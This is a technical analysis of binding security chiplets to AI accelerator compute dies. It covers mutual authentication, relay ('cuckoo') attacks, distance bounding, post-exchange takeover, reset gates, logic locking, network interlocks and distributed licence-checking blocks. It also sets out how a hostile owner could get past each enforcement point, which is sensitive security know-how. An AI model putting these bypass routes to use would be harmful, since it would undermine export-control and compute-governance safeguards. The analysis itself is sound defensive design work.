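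The security chiplet gets power first so that it is ready when the compute die starts. Security shouldn't depend on this order, because the owner controls the power supply. If the compute die starts first, it should wait. It matters much more which circuit holds the arithmetic units in reset, where they do nothing. If the chiplet did this through a wire, an attacker could cut the wire and apply the voltage that means "run". The enforcement point inside the compute die should therefore hold the reset from the moment power arrives until the exchange is complete, so that the arithmetic units stay in reset if the owner removes the chiplet.

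Both dies start from code in permanent memory, check their own firmware and read their fuses. If a compute die finds an empty pairing record, or one with more wrong bits than its error correction can repair, it stops booting.

Next, each die generates a 128-bit nonce and sends it to the other. The signatures that follow must cover the new nonces, so an attacker can't reuse recordings of earlier boots. This depends on good random numbers. An attacker who could make the compute die's generator repeat its output could still use recordings, so the die should test the generator at each start and stop if the output looks stuck.

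The dies then exchange public keys. The compute die hashes the chiplet's key and compares the result with the hash stored in its fuses. A genuine chiplet from another accelerator fails this check, and so does an imitation with its own key. The chiplet checks the compute die's key in the same way, so an owner can't get it to serve a ninth compute die. Electrical noise could damage a message and cause a mismatch, so the die can ask for the key again two or three times. If the keys still don't match, it should stay in reset until the next power-up.

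An imitation could still send a copy of the right public key, which isn't secret, so each die also has to sign something with its private key. The same signature can protect the exchange that sets up a session key, and a common method for this is Diffie–Hellman. Both dies use the same large prime number p and base g. The compute die generates a secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by p. The chiplet generates a secret number b and sends the remainder of gᵇ. Each die raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder again, which gives both dies the remainder of gᵃᵇ. With the toy values p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, the dies send 4 and 10 and both get 18. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody who sees only the two messages can feasibly work out the result, at least without a large quantum computer.

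Each die signs a message that contains both nonces, both identities and both Diffie–Hellman values. An imitation die without the private key can't produce the signature. An attacker between the dies can't substitute other Diffie–Hellman values, because the signatures cover the originals. If a signature is wrong, the die discards everything from the attempt and stays in reset.

The dies now hash their shared number with the nonces and identities to get two session keys, one for each direction. Each die uses its sending key to compute a check value over all the earlier messages, then sends that value to the other die. It won't match the value the receiver computes if somebody altered any of those messages, for instance to make both dies fall back to an older, weaker method. If either check fails, the dies delete the keys and start again with new nonces.

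Finally, the chiplet checks its licence and sends a permission with a message number and a check value. The enforcement point verifies both and releases the arithmetic units. A forged permission fails because the attacker doesn't have the session key, and a repeated one fails because its number is old. If the licence has expired, the chiplet can send an authenticated refusal instead, so the operator can tell an expired licence from a broken part.

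Mutual authentication adds little delay at boot. Tashdid and colleagues cite 1 to 10 milliseconds for the operations in PQC-HI, an earlier quantum-resistant scheme for authenticating chiplets. If the security chiplet spent 10 milliseconds on each of the eight compute dies in turn, the total would be 80 milliseconds, while the server may take minutes to start.

### Errors and old firmware

The closest published procedure is a draft for data-centre computers, Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026). It protects the connection between a processor and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that stores keys and a record of the software that has started. (The "interposer" in the title is a device that an attacker inserts into the wires, not the layer under the dies.)

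If the processor's software detects a dropped or changed message, it ends the session, destroys the session's secrets and gives up the ability to use its identity key until the next reset. This rule would also be sensible for an accelerator. If the accelerator disabled itself permanently instead, an honest owner would lose it because of a loose connection, and allowing unlimited retries would let an attacker keep trying indefinitely. The draft doesn't cover denial of service, but that matters less here than in most security work because an owner who blocks the messages stops only their own accelerator.

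A valid signature doesn't show which firmware the signer is running. If an old version of the chiplet's firmware had a flaw that let anyone obtain a permission, an owner who reinstalled that version would still pass the whole exchange, because the private key would be the same. The Trusted Computing Group addresses this by making the key depend on the firmware. The root of trust in the processor hashes the firmware at each start and derives a key pair from that hash and a permanent device secret. Different firmware produces a different key, and the key's certificate includes the hash.

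If a compute die stored the hash of such a firmware-dependent key in fuses, which can't be rewritten, the first firmware update would break the pair. The draft also doesn't explain how to carry over TPM objects tied to the old key, which is a related gap. For paired dies, the record should instead refer to a permanent identity key, which signs a certificate for the current firmware's key. The compute die could then also reject any firmware older than the minimum version stored in its fuses.

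### The right answers from the wrong place

In a relay attack, all these steps can succeed while the security chiplet is in another building. The nonces are new, the public key matches the fuses and the signatures are valid. The two dies agree on a session key that the attacker doesn't have, but the attacker can pass messages along without it. The exchange proves that the holder of a certain private key took part, but it doesn't show where that holder is.

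Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, described a closely related attack and named it the cuckoo attack. A user queries the TPM in a computer to check whether the computer is safe. Malware on that computer forwards the query to the attacker's own computer. The TPM there has a valid certificate and correctly reports that its computer runs clean software, so the user trusts the infected one. Cryptographers knew the general technique as the chess grandmaster problem, in which a beginner plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other.

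Parno formalized the problem in logic, with six axioms and five assumptions, and derived the contradiction that the user's computer is both trusted and untrusted. The faulty axiom was that if a computer reports that it contains a TPM, it does. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help, because it proves only that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, not which one.

To repair the axiom, either the user can connect to the TPM through a dedicated hardware channel, or a trusted person can vouch that this particular TPM is in this particular computer. A pairing record is the second kind of repair, with the accelerator's maker as the trusted person.

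Parno preferred the dedicated channel under a model in which the user is honest and somebody the user trusts vouches that the computer is physically secure. The wires between two dies in a package resemble such a channel, but the owner of an accelerator can open the package and reroute them, so they are trustworthy only to the extent that this is difficult.

### What pairing leaves to the relay

The original cuckoo attack fails against a paired compute die because the key of another accelerator's chiplet doesn't match the die's fuses. Without pairing, an attacker could connect a thousand compute dies to one licensed chiplet, much as pay-television pirates shared one viewing card among many homes. With pairing, each package needs its own chiplet at the far end of the relay, so the attacker has to separate every chiplet from its compute dies without damaging either, then keep it powered and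 connected.

With pairing, the owner also gains less from a relay. A relayed chiplet still applies its licence and counts the work it permits, so the relay by itself doesn't unlock anything and mainly lets the owner lie about location. Pairing therefore leaves the relay possible, but changes it from an easy attack on every restriction into one that takes laborious work on each unit and mostly defeats only the restriction on location.

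A time limit on the answers could stop a distant relay, but ordinary signatures are too slow and too variable in timing for this to work. Parno found that the TPMs of 2008 took half a second or more to identify themselves, and that the time varied considerably even on a single chip. Light could circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM computed a signature.

Modern circuits are much faster, but signing can still take long enough to hide the delay from a distant relay, so it is better to time something simpler. In distance bounding, a method by Stefan Brands and David Chaum that Parno considered for TPMs, the slow signature comes after the timed part. The chiplet first commits to a list of random bits. The compute die then sends single bits, and the chiplet answers each one immediately by combining it with the next bit on its list. After the last round, the chiplet reveals the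 list and signs a record of all the bits. To answer in time, an attacker has to guess each of the compute die's bits in advance. Over 64 rounds, the chance of guessing every bit correctly is 1 in 2⁶⁴.

If the compute die allowed 5 nanoseconds more than the normal reply time, a signal in optical fibre could travel only about a metre round trip in the extra time, so the chiplet would have to be within half a metre. This would prevent a relay to another country, but not one to the next circuit board. Using such a time limit to bind chiplets is only a proposal, and it needs a small circuit on each die that the attacker can't speed up.

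A time limit also doesn't stop an attacker who has extracted the chiplet's private key, because an imitation chiplet with that key could sit in the original's place and answer just as quickly. Parno points out that cutting off the network fails for the same reason. Someone who physically holds a TPM can extract its key and give it to the malware, which then imitates the TPM locally, without a network connection.

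### Taking over after the exchange

If the chiplet sent its permissions in unprotected messages after mutual authentication succeeded, an attacker could disconnect the chiplet and send permissions from another circuit until the next boot.

The Trusted Computing Group describes a similar attack on TPMs. The attacker lets the processor's first boot software find the genuine TPM, then swaps in another to receive the next stage's measurements. In the meantime, the attacker gives the genuine TPM a false record before swapping it back. Two rules prevent this. Every message goes through the protected session, and each boot stage passes the TPM's public key to the next, which checks that it is still dealing with the same chip. A compute die whose control software starts in several stages would need the second rule as well.

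Session keys protect against takeover much better than they protect against a relay. If every message carries a check value and a sequence number, an attacker can't forge, alter or reuse a permission. The attacker can still delay or drop messages, but if each permission expires after, say, one second, a dropped message only halts the accelerator.

An attacker might also reset one die while the other keeps running. In the draft's example, a false signal on the reset line makes the TPM erase its record as if the computer had restarted, and the attacker then writes a new one. The draft's remedy is a marker in the TPM that a reset erases and only a key from early in the boot can recreate. Two dies that share a session key have a simpler protection if they keep the key in memory that a reset erases. After the chiplet is reset, its next message will fail the check, and the compute die should then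 go back into reset and require a full exchange, rather than agree on a new key while the arithmetic units are running.

Repeating the whole exchange periodically adds a little more protection. An attacker who reads a session key out of a working die can use it only until the next exchange. One 10-millisecond exchange a minute with each of eight compute dies would occupy the chiplet for only 0.13 per cent of its time. But repetition doesn't stop a relay attack, because the attacker can relay later exchanges as easily as the first by keeping the connection running.

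That obligation may be a nuisance in a large training run. If permissions expire after a second and each of 1,000 relays is interrupted for longer than that once a month (an illustrative rate), something stops about every 43 minutes. An attacker who runs all the relays over one reliable line would have fewer separate stoppages, because the interruptions would coincide.

### Two roots of trust on NVIDIA's boards

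NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has two security processors on separate chips. One is the Foundation Security Processor, a small processor inside the accelerator itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts from unchangeable memory as soon as the accelerator gets power, on both Hopper and the later Blackwell generation. When it is ready, the driver on the server sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, with a hash, a public key and a signature. The processor checks the signature, starts the firmware and reports success or an error. That firmware then checks and loads the accelerator's main control software.

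The other is an external root of trust, a separate chip on the board. According to a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about Hopper's security processors, the external chip starts first, controls the flash memory that holds the firmware, and authenticates and loads the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor. That processor's own permanent code then authenticates the firmware again. The external chip can also report on itself and on the contents of the flash memory without going through the accelerator.

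This arrangement shows that a maker can coordinate two roots of trust at every boot in a mass-produced accelerator, but it doesn't bind the two chips together. Both checks establish that the firmware is authentic, and the same firmware would pass on any other board of the type, so the checks would still pass if somebody swapped the external chips of two boards. The forum's description of the boot order also marks the external chip "if present", which suggests that the accelerator can start without it. Neither description mentions that either chip keeps a record of the individual chip it is paired with.

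Adding such a record would require only modest engineering work, because the accelerator already has fuses, keys and a processor that can block unsigned firmware from starting.

### What the standards provide

A maker could use an existing standard for these messages, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) from the industry group DMTF. Devices use SPDM to present certificates, answer challenges and report on their firmware. According to the Trusted Computing Group, version 1.2 and later also let two devices authenticate each other and agree on session keys, and a companion standard protects the data they send afterwards. SPDM could carry nearly everything in the worked example from the nonces to the session key. DMTF (2025) announced an extension to quantum-resistant cryptography.

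At the end of an SPDM exchange, the compute die has a public key and good evidence that its partner holds the matching private key. The designer still has to make the die compare that public key with a stored record and stay in reset if they differ. The Trusted Computing Group's draft uses SPDM but deliberately omits this comparison. Its TPM and processor need no explicit pairing, and a remote computer, the verifier, determines whether the two belong together. That suits a cloud company that wants to detect tampering with its own machines. It does little against a hostile owner, who can ignore the verifier's result unless the accelerator needs the verifier's approval to run. The draft also doesn't cover attacks that involve opening a chip's package, which an owner may have to do to reach the wires between two dies.

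Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is the main open standard for the wires inside a package. Its security provisions have grown in stages. The UCIe Consortium's tutorial *Software Manageability & Security* (2023) already called for a full root of trust in one "anchor" die, a small local one in every other chiplet, and no secret keys sent unprotected between dies. According to the slides, opening the package exposes the connections, which makes it easier to insert a device between the dies or to disturb them with electromagnetic pulses.

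UCIe 2.0 introduced a management system for chiplets. Version 3.0 added the ability to load firmware before the main connection is fully running, according to Verification Academy's *Verifying the Evolving UCIe Landscape*. This is useful for binding because a compute die could complete authentication before any working data can reach it.

The consortium released the current version, 4.0, on 12 November 2026, and TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration* reproduces the announcement. The new version gives chiplets a trusted way to report their state, designed to expose false reports, and has management channels that reveal unauthorised changes in both directions. It also improves the handling of resets, one of the weak points exploited in the attacks on TPMs. These features would help a designer protect permissions as they cross the package,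 but none of the features in the announcement requires a die to stop working next to an unrecorded neighbour.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, is also working on chiplets. Its Foundation Chiplet System Architecture, which the processor designer Arm contributed in 2025, is meant to set common rules so that chiplets from different companies can work together. Pairing conflicts with that goal, since it makes a die reject every partner but one. There is little reason for interoperability standards to require pairing, and a maker who wants it will probably have to add it privately on top of them.

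### A vendor's division of labour

Rambus, which sells security circuits to chip designers, offers a more complete design. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, an article that promotes the company's products, describes one main security chiplet with a full root of trust and smaller, subordinate roots of trust in the other chiplets. Each subordinate root stores its chiplet's identity, checks its firmware and opens protected sessions. The main root controls which identities are acceptable, which firmware versions may run and when debugging is allowed. Rambus sells a product family for each role, but the article gives no test results for the two used together.

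The article distinguishes having an identity from being trusted, a distinction the standards leave to the designer. However, it has the main security chiplet decide which chiplets to trust, and a hostile owner wants to remove that chiplet. If the compute dies rely on the main chiplet to reject bad partners, nothing else can reject a false main chiplet or refuse to run without one. The subordinate root of trust in each compute die would need its own copy of the pairing record and its own authority to keep the arithmetic units in reset.

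Each chiplet's main processor also often controls its subordinate circuits, switching on the services it needs. This is convenient when the defender can trust the chiplet's software. In an accelerator, the owner may be able to influence that software, so the software shouldn't be able to switch off the partner check.

### SAFE-SiP and AuthenTree

Two academic designs from 2025 have measured overheads, though the circuits exist only as design files. Both are for packages that combine chiplets from many companies. In both, a chiplet's "signature" is a bit pattern that identifies it, perhaps derived from small physical differences, rather than something made with a private key.

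SAFE-SiP, by Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, hides this pattern from the other companies involved. A circuit in the chiplet garbles the pattern, replacing each bit with a random bit and a random label so that an observer can't tell which value stands for 0 and which for 1. Garbling turns W bits into W × κ bits, where κ is a security setting, so a 64-bit pattern with κ = 64 becomes 4,096 bits. The chiplet then hashes the result, and a trusted chiplet from the company that assembles the package compares the hash with reference data from the chiplet's vendor. After the first match, the package stores the hash permanently. At later boots, it compares new hashes with the stored one and disables any chiplet whose hash doesn't match.

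The three researchers added the circuit to five open designs: four general-purpose processors (Ariane, CVA6, OR1200 and one named simply RISC-V) and NVDLA, NVIDIA's small deep-learning accelerator. Using design software, they estimated that area increased by an average of 3.05 per cent. Power rose by 2 per cent in NVDLA but by up to 34 per cent in CVA6, which used the least power before the change. The check takes up to 192 clock cycles. Each cycle must last at least 8.5 nanoseconds, the delay of the slowest path in the circuit, so a check that uses all 192 cycles takes at least 1.6 microseconds.

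The repeated check at boot has a problem with replay. If a chiplet produces the same hash each time, an owner who records it once can play it back. If it uses new random bits each time, the new hash won't match the stored one. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman claim the check resists replay because an attacker would need at least 2¹⁹² guesses, but playing back a recording requires no guesses.

AuthenTree, by Tashdid and colleagues, drops the garbling and adds a new nonce to every session to prevent replay. Several chiplets from the assembling company authenticate each other and then check the rest together, instead of relying on one trusted chiplet. If a chiplet fails the check, a different group checks it again, over different wires where possible. A second failure suggests that the problem is in the chiplet, while a pass suggests that it was in the first set of wires.

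On the same five designs, the circuit took up about 7,000 square micrometres, between 0.48 per cent of OR1200 and 2.02 per cent of CVA6. These percentages are high only because the designs are tiny. On a compute die of 800 square millimetres, the circuit would take up less than a thousandth of one per cent. It needs 96 clock cycles, or 96 nanoseconds at 1 gigahertz, which is below the latency of 1 microsecond that the paper reports.

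The overhead estimates should carry over to an accelerator reasonably well, but the security results mostly don't. To test for tampering, Tashdid and colleagues changed bits of the pattern or left out one participant's share, and measured how many bits of the hash changed. The changes were large, as they would be with any good hash function, and they show that the package would detect a damaged or counterfeit chiplet. That is the right test for an untrusted supply chain, but a hostile owner can relay the unaltered pattern from the genuine chiplet, or wait until the check is over, since AuthenTree authenticates once and leaves later messages unprotected.

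Spreading the decision over several chiplets also helps less when one person physically controls all of them and the wires between them. AuthenTree lets a package accept new or replacement chiplets without reauthorising the whole system. That would help an honest assembler, but in an accelerator it would also provide a way to swap the security chiplet.

The speed may be the most useful result. A hash always takes the same number of cycles, so it suits a time limit much better than a signature. Once two paired dies have a session key, the compute die could send a nonce and expect a hash of the nonce and the key 96 nanoseconds later. With 10 nanoseconds of tolerance, a relay over optical fibre could reach a chiplet at most a metre away, unless the attacker made that chiplet run faster.

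## Compute dies that refuse to run alone

Mutual authentication checks whether the recorded partner is present, but the result has no effect until the enforcement point, a circuit in the compute die, acts on it. An attacker who can make that circuit let work through doesn't need to steal a key or touch the security chiplet, so strong cryptography can't make up for a weak enforcement point.

A designer can build the enforcement point in at least four ways. The compute die can wait for a single approval signal, need data that only the chiplet can unlock, depend on the chiplet for memory or network access, or contain thousands of small locks that each check for permission.

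### A single yes or no

The enforcement point with the least overhead is a gate on the compute die's reset or on its clock, the regular pulse that moves a circuit from one step to the next. A single signal then controls whether the whole die can compute. The gate takes up almost no silicon and doesn't slow the arithmetic.

NVIDIA's H100 boards already have a similar check, in which an external security chip must approve the firmware before the accelerator boots. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), by the flexHEG study's first author, James Petrie, proposes building on this check. The signed firmware would refuse all computation until it had a valid licence for that device. Each licence would allow a set number of clock cycles, such as 10¹⁵, or about a week at 1.7 gigahertz. The firmware would count them down and halt the accelerator at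 zero. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months.

The proposal gives a specific defence against most of the attacks it considers, but for an attacker who disables the halting mechanism, it states only that the defence will depend on the implementation. This enforcement point is the weakest part of any design that ends in a single yes or no, because fault injection or circuit editing needs to succeed in only one place. A designer can replace the single-wire signal with a long bit pattern that is hard to produce by accident. Petrie and Aarne also mention a common defence in which the chip repeats important steps and compares the results. These measures help, but if all the repeated steps feed the same reset line, an attacker can still target that line alone.

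A gate can also require approval for each job. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. Its gate is the only route from the processor to the control registers of a small matrix-multiplication accelerator. A separate board, standing in for the security chiplet, approves each job by encrypting its 12 register settings and adding a check value and a sequence number. The gate decrypts the whole job into a holding buffer, checks it, and records the sequence number as used before passing the settings to the accelerator.

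Holding back the whole job blocks unapproved configurations that can get through when each setting is checked separately. In a software model, El-Hadedy tried 11,000 mixtures of two approved jobs on a gate that checked settings separately, and 8,000 of them started the accelerator with a configuration that nobody had approved. A gate that checked whole jobs let none of them through. In the hardware tests, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 attempts to submit a job that had been changed or already used. A formal proof extends the result to all possible inputs, although it treats the cipher as a black box.

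The gate uses about 7 per cent of the FPGA's basic logic elements and adds about 10 microseconds to each job. That is about 1.4 per cent of the shorter jobs, which took roughly 0.7 milliseconds, and 0.5 per cent of the longer ones, which took roughly 2.1. An accelerator that started 10,000 very short jobs a second would lose up to a tenth of its time, unless the gate checked each job while the previous one was running. El-Hadedy didn't measure how long the approving board takes, which would matter if a small chiplet had to approve every job.

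These results depend on trusted control of the gate's key, reset, clock and configuration, and El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope. A reset erases the key and the record of used jobs, so anyone who can reset the gate and load a new key can approve their own work. The owner of an accelerator controls its power and may be able to reach its reset line. A gate in a compute die would therefore have to get its key from a new exchange with the paired chiplet after every reset, never from the server's software.

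### Data that only the chiplet can unlock

A designer can leave the compute die without data it needs to run, instead of blocking a complete die. The security chiplet would hold the key to the compute die's firmware, or to calibration data such as timing and voltage settings, and would supply the decrypted data at each boot. This requires only some storage, a decryption circuit and a slightly longer boot.

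Petrie and Aarne consider the idea for a sealed enclosure whose secret key disappears when somebody opens it. They doubt it would stop a sophisticated attacker, because obtaining the firmware once would be enough to unlock every device. A single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak the firmware.

Encrypting the firmware with a different key for each accelerator doesn't solve this, because the decrypted copy is the same everywhere. Data that differ from die to die might. Calibration data are the natural candidate, since no two dies are exactly alike and settings copied from one may not work in another. But they protect very little if the die or its owner can find the right settings by measurement, and Petrie and Aarne note that a leaked tuning procedure would be as useful to an attacker as leaked firmware. Suppose a die needs 100 settings with 256 possible values each. Nobody could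 try all 256¹⁰⁰ combinations, but if the owner can test each setting separately, 25,600 trials are enough.

Logic locking is one way to make a die depend on random data, which cannot be rediscovered. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) describes it as inserting extra gates so that a circuit works correctly only with the right key. The key is normally the same in every copy of a design, because the factory prints all the dies from the same mask. A designer can still give each die its own unlocking value by combining the common key with a random number stored in the die's fuses. If the common key is 1011 and the fuses hold 0110, the chiplet supplies 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the fuse number differ. The die combines 1101 with its fuse number in the same way to recover 1011.

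An unlocking value copied from one die would fail in another, because their fuses hold different numbers. But all the dies still depend on a common key, and an attacker who learns both the fuses and the unlocking value of one die can calculate it. The attacker then needs only the fuses of any other die to unlock it.

The lock could also go on the wires between the dies. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (2020) describes small circuits at both ends of a connection that scramble the order of the wires according to a key. For n wires this takes about n log₂ n key bits, or 384 bits for 64 wires. The scheme is meant to protect a design from copying. It would be much weaker than encryption against an owner with a working accelerator, because anyone who can compare the data at both ends can work out a fixed wire order.

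Unique data for each die can therefore answer Petrie and Aarne's objection, but only if the data are random and nobody can calculate them from something that all the dies share. The attacker must then extract the data from each die separately. But one extraction per die is enough, because the same data will start that die for the rest of its life, with or without the chiplet.

A stricter compute die could accept firmware only within an authenticated session with its own chiplet, which would make a leaked copy useless by itself. The protection would then come from the circuit that rejects firmware from other sources, and keeping the firmware secret would add little. The design would again depend on a single accept-or-reject check.

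### A function the accelerator needs

The security chiplet can also do some of the work the accelerator needs. The main example is Petrie and Aarne's interlock, the component on the only path into the accelerator. If the interlock handles all network traffic, an accelerator without it can't exchange data with others and so is of little use for training a large model. The interlock encrypts everything that leaves the secure enclosure. At the start of a job, each guarantee processor generates a session key and sends it only to the approved accelerators, so the guarantee processors also control which accelerators can work together.

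The interlock's position determines how much traffic it must process. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second for memory, 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink (NVIDIA's direct connection between accelerators) and 128 gigabytes per second for PCIe, which leads to the wider network. Modern network controllers carry up to 100 gigabytes per second, and many have built-in encryption circuits. An interlock on the PCIe connection would have to handle slightly more traffic than these controllers, while one on NVLink would have to handle nine times as much and one on the memory path thirty times as much.

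Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating data takes 75 operations per byte. The AES-256 cipher runs 14 rounds with about four operations per byte in each, or about 56, which they round down to 50. Authentication adds another 25. They compare this work with the H100's peak rate of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second.

| Path | Calculation | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
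| Memory | 3,000 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) | 11.4% |
| NVLink | 900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) | 3.4% |
| PCIe | 128 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) | 0.48% |

These agree with their results of roughly 11, 3 and 0.5 per cent. Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory figure of 3,000 × 10⁹, which would give 11 per cent again. This is probably a misprint, since the stated 0.5 per cent is correct for 128 × 10⁹. The estimates are only accurate to an order of magnitude. Without rounding 56 operations down to 50, the memory share would be 12.7 per cent, but circuits built for encryption would do the same work with less power and silicon than general arithmetic units.

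For connections too fast to protect completely, Petrie and Aarne suggest random checks. The sender attaches a genuine check value to some blocks of data, chosen by a secret random sequence, and a fake one to the rest. If the receiver verifies 1 block in 100, a single altered block has a 99 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that 500 altered blocks all pass is only 0.7 per cent. A substitute interlock would therefore be detected almost immediately. The data would no longer be confidential, but binding doesn't require confidentiality.

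The weakness is that an ordinary component may be able to perform the same function. For example, an owner might replace a network interlock with a plain network controller. Accelerators that still had their interlocks would not exchange data with the altered one, since it would lack the keys, but an owner who replaced every interlock in a cluster wouldn't need the keys. The compute die therefore has to require authenticated data from its own interlock, so it needs an enforcement point too. This one is at least harder to bypass than a reset gate, because it lies across a wide, fast connection in constant use. An attacker would have to reroute the whole connection instead of changing one signal.

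The performance overhead is uncertain. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) expected a dedicated security chiplet to become a bottleneck for traffic between dies, which is one reason they put their checks in an active interposer. When they laid out their 64-core research design as a single chip, adding the security circuits and related changes increased the area of the logic cells by 2.5 per cent and power by 13.9 per cent. Those cores are tiny compared with an AI accelerator, so the percentages probably don't apply to one. Ansari lists the overhead of passing all of an accelerator's input and output through a guarantee processor as an open engineering question.

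Memory is harder to replace than a network controller. In *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025), Petrie proposed an open-source chiplet beneath the HBM stacks. It would observe memory traffic directly, take snapshots of the memory's contents and recompute random samples of the accelerator's work. Accelerators from several makers could use it because they share the HBM standard, and its position under the memory would make tampering difficult. If six stacks shared 3 terabytes per second equally, a chiplet under each one would have to handle 500 gigabytes per second.

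That proposal is meant to prove what an accelerator has done, without trusting the compute die. To bind the compute die, the chiplet would also have to withhold data when it has no valid licence. The compute die would have to reject ordinary HBM too, because otherwise an owner who had ordinary stacks could fit those instead.

Changes in memory design might help prevent compute dies from running alone. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026) considers dividing the HBM controller between the processor and the base die, the bottom layer of the memory stack. A compute die designed for such memory would lack part of the controller and probably couldn't use an ordinary stack. It would still work with any stack of the new type, so individual pairing would need a separate check.

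### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of security blocks over the compute die to avoid a single point of failure. Each block is a small circuit that performs an essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its permission runs out. The design has not been implemented.

Every block has a usage allowance, a counter that starts at zero each time the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the accelerator's owner passes it to an outside authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit and adds the licensed amount to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero. An attacker can't steal the signing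 key from the block, because the block contains only the public key.

The signature check needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors at about four per gate. A random number generator can need as few as 70 transistors. With 10,000 blocks, the total is 40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Transistor counts are only a rough guide to area, since memory packs transistors more densely than logic does, but the overhead should be small.

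Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes for the nonce data is too low for that many blocks. A 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes, so 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes, and 10 kilobytes is enough for only 625. The calculation for repeated nonces also contains an error. It assumes 1,000 blocks in each of a million chips and two licences a day for five years, which makes 3.65 × 10¹² licences, but the stated total is ten times higher, as it would be with 10,000 blocks. Neither error affects the security argument, because even with the higher total the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵. The amount of data could matter in data centres without an internet connection. Petrie expects their owners to worry that the nonces might carry secrets out, and random-looking data are hard to inspect.

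The larger problem is the number of signatures the authoriser must produce. With 10,000 blocks in each of 100,000 accelerators, one round of licences requires a billion, and two rounds a day would require about 23,000 per second. Blocks could share a signature, but each would then need extra circuitry to verify that the signature covered its own nonce.

In return, an attacker has to get past most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. If an attacker could defeat each block with 99.9 per cent reliability, the chance of defeating all 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000. This somewhat exaggerates the protection, because an accelerator can be useful with a few dead parts, and makers already sell accelerators with some units switched off. The calculation also treats the blocks as independent, but they share a design, so a flaw in the licence check would open all of them at once, in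 every accelerator. The risk of such a class break makes the common design, along with the authoriser's key, the weakest part.

Petrie proposes mixing several types of block so that a single flaw would no longer open all of them. One type replaces the random number generator with a counter in antifuses, which needs about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. Another uses secret keys instead of signatures. A third uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 random bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence must contain the 50 that the nonce selects. After 100 licences an attacker might know half the bits, and Petrie estimates that forging a licence would then take 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one guess per second. The secret keys and the random bits do bring back stored secrets that an attacker can try to read.

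Much of the engineering remains to be done, and Petrie acknowledges that leading accelerator designers would need to do a good deal of it. Petrie also acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the die's physical layout, where signals must arrive within strict time limits. Auditors would have to check the layout for useful paths that avoid the blocks. Outsiders could trust the result only after examining the design, the manufacturing and the handling of the keys in detail.

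### When the chiplet only carries licences

Petrie's blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, which would include a security chiplet. The chiplet might collect the nonces, fetch the licences and deliver them to the blocks. An attacker who removed it would gain nothing, because the blocks would still stop when their allowances ran out. An honest owner could deliver the licences by another route. The restriction on use therefore doesn't require binding such a chiplet to the compute dies.

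Binding matters again if the chiplet makes its own decisions, for example by signing the permissions itself so that the accelerator can run without contacting an outside authoriser. The blocks then need the chiplet's public key. Petrie prefers to build the key into the circuit, but the mask prints the same key in every die, so every chiplet would need the same private key, and anyone who stole a copy could authorise every accelerator. If each block instead stored a 256-bit hash of its own chiplet's key in fuses, a compute die with 10,000 blocks would need 2.56 million fuse bits. A single shared record would need only 256, but the circuit that delivers it to the blocks would then be a single point of failure, which the blocks were supposed to eliminate.

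It may be better to have the chiplet report on use and the authoriser grant permission to run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that firmware-enforced licences could be renewed only after auditors receive evidence that past use followed the rules. If this evidence had to be signed by the chiplet registered for that accelerator, an owner who removed the chiplet would soon run out of licences. The authoriser would keep the pairing record, and the blocks wouldn't need one. However, the accelerator could keep running until its current allowance ran out, and the removed chiplet could still sign reports from elsewhere through a relay.

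### Refusal by default

Petrie gives a further reason for refusal by default: nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded accelerator in an unknown place with no internet connection. If the usage allowance starts at zero, an accelerator that receives no signal does not run.

Every block loses its remaining allowance in a power cut. If the whole fleet of 100,000 accelerators lost power, it would suddenly need a billion signatures. An authoriser with just enough capacity for two rounds a day would take 12 hours to restart everything. To restart the fleet faster, the authoriser would need a lot of spare capacity, or some blocks would have to keep their allowance in memory that survives a power cut and that the owner can't restore to an earlier value.

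The size of the allowance involves a similar compromise. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't immediately stop honest work, but an owner who loses the right to use the accelerators can then also continue for days. The blocks should also limit the total allowance, because if each new licence adds to it, an owner could collect a year's worth in advance and keep the power on.

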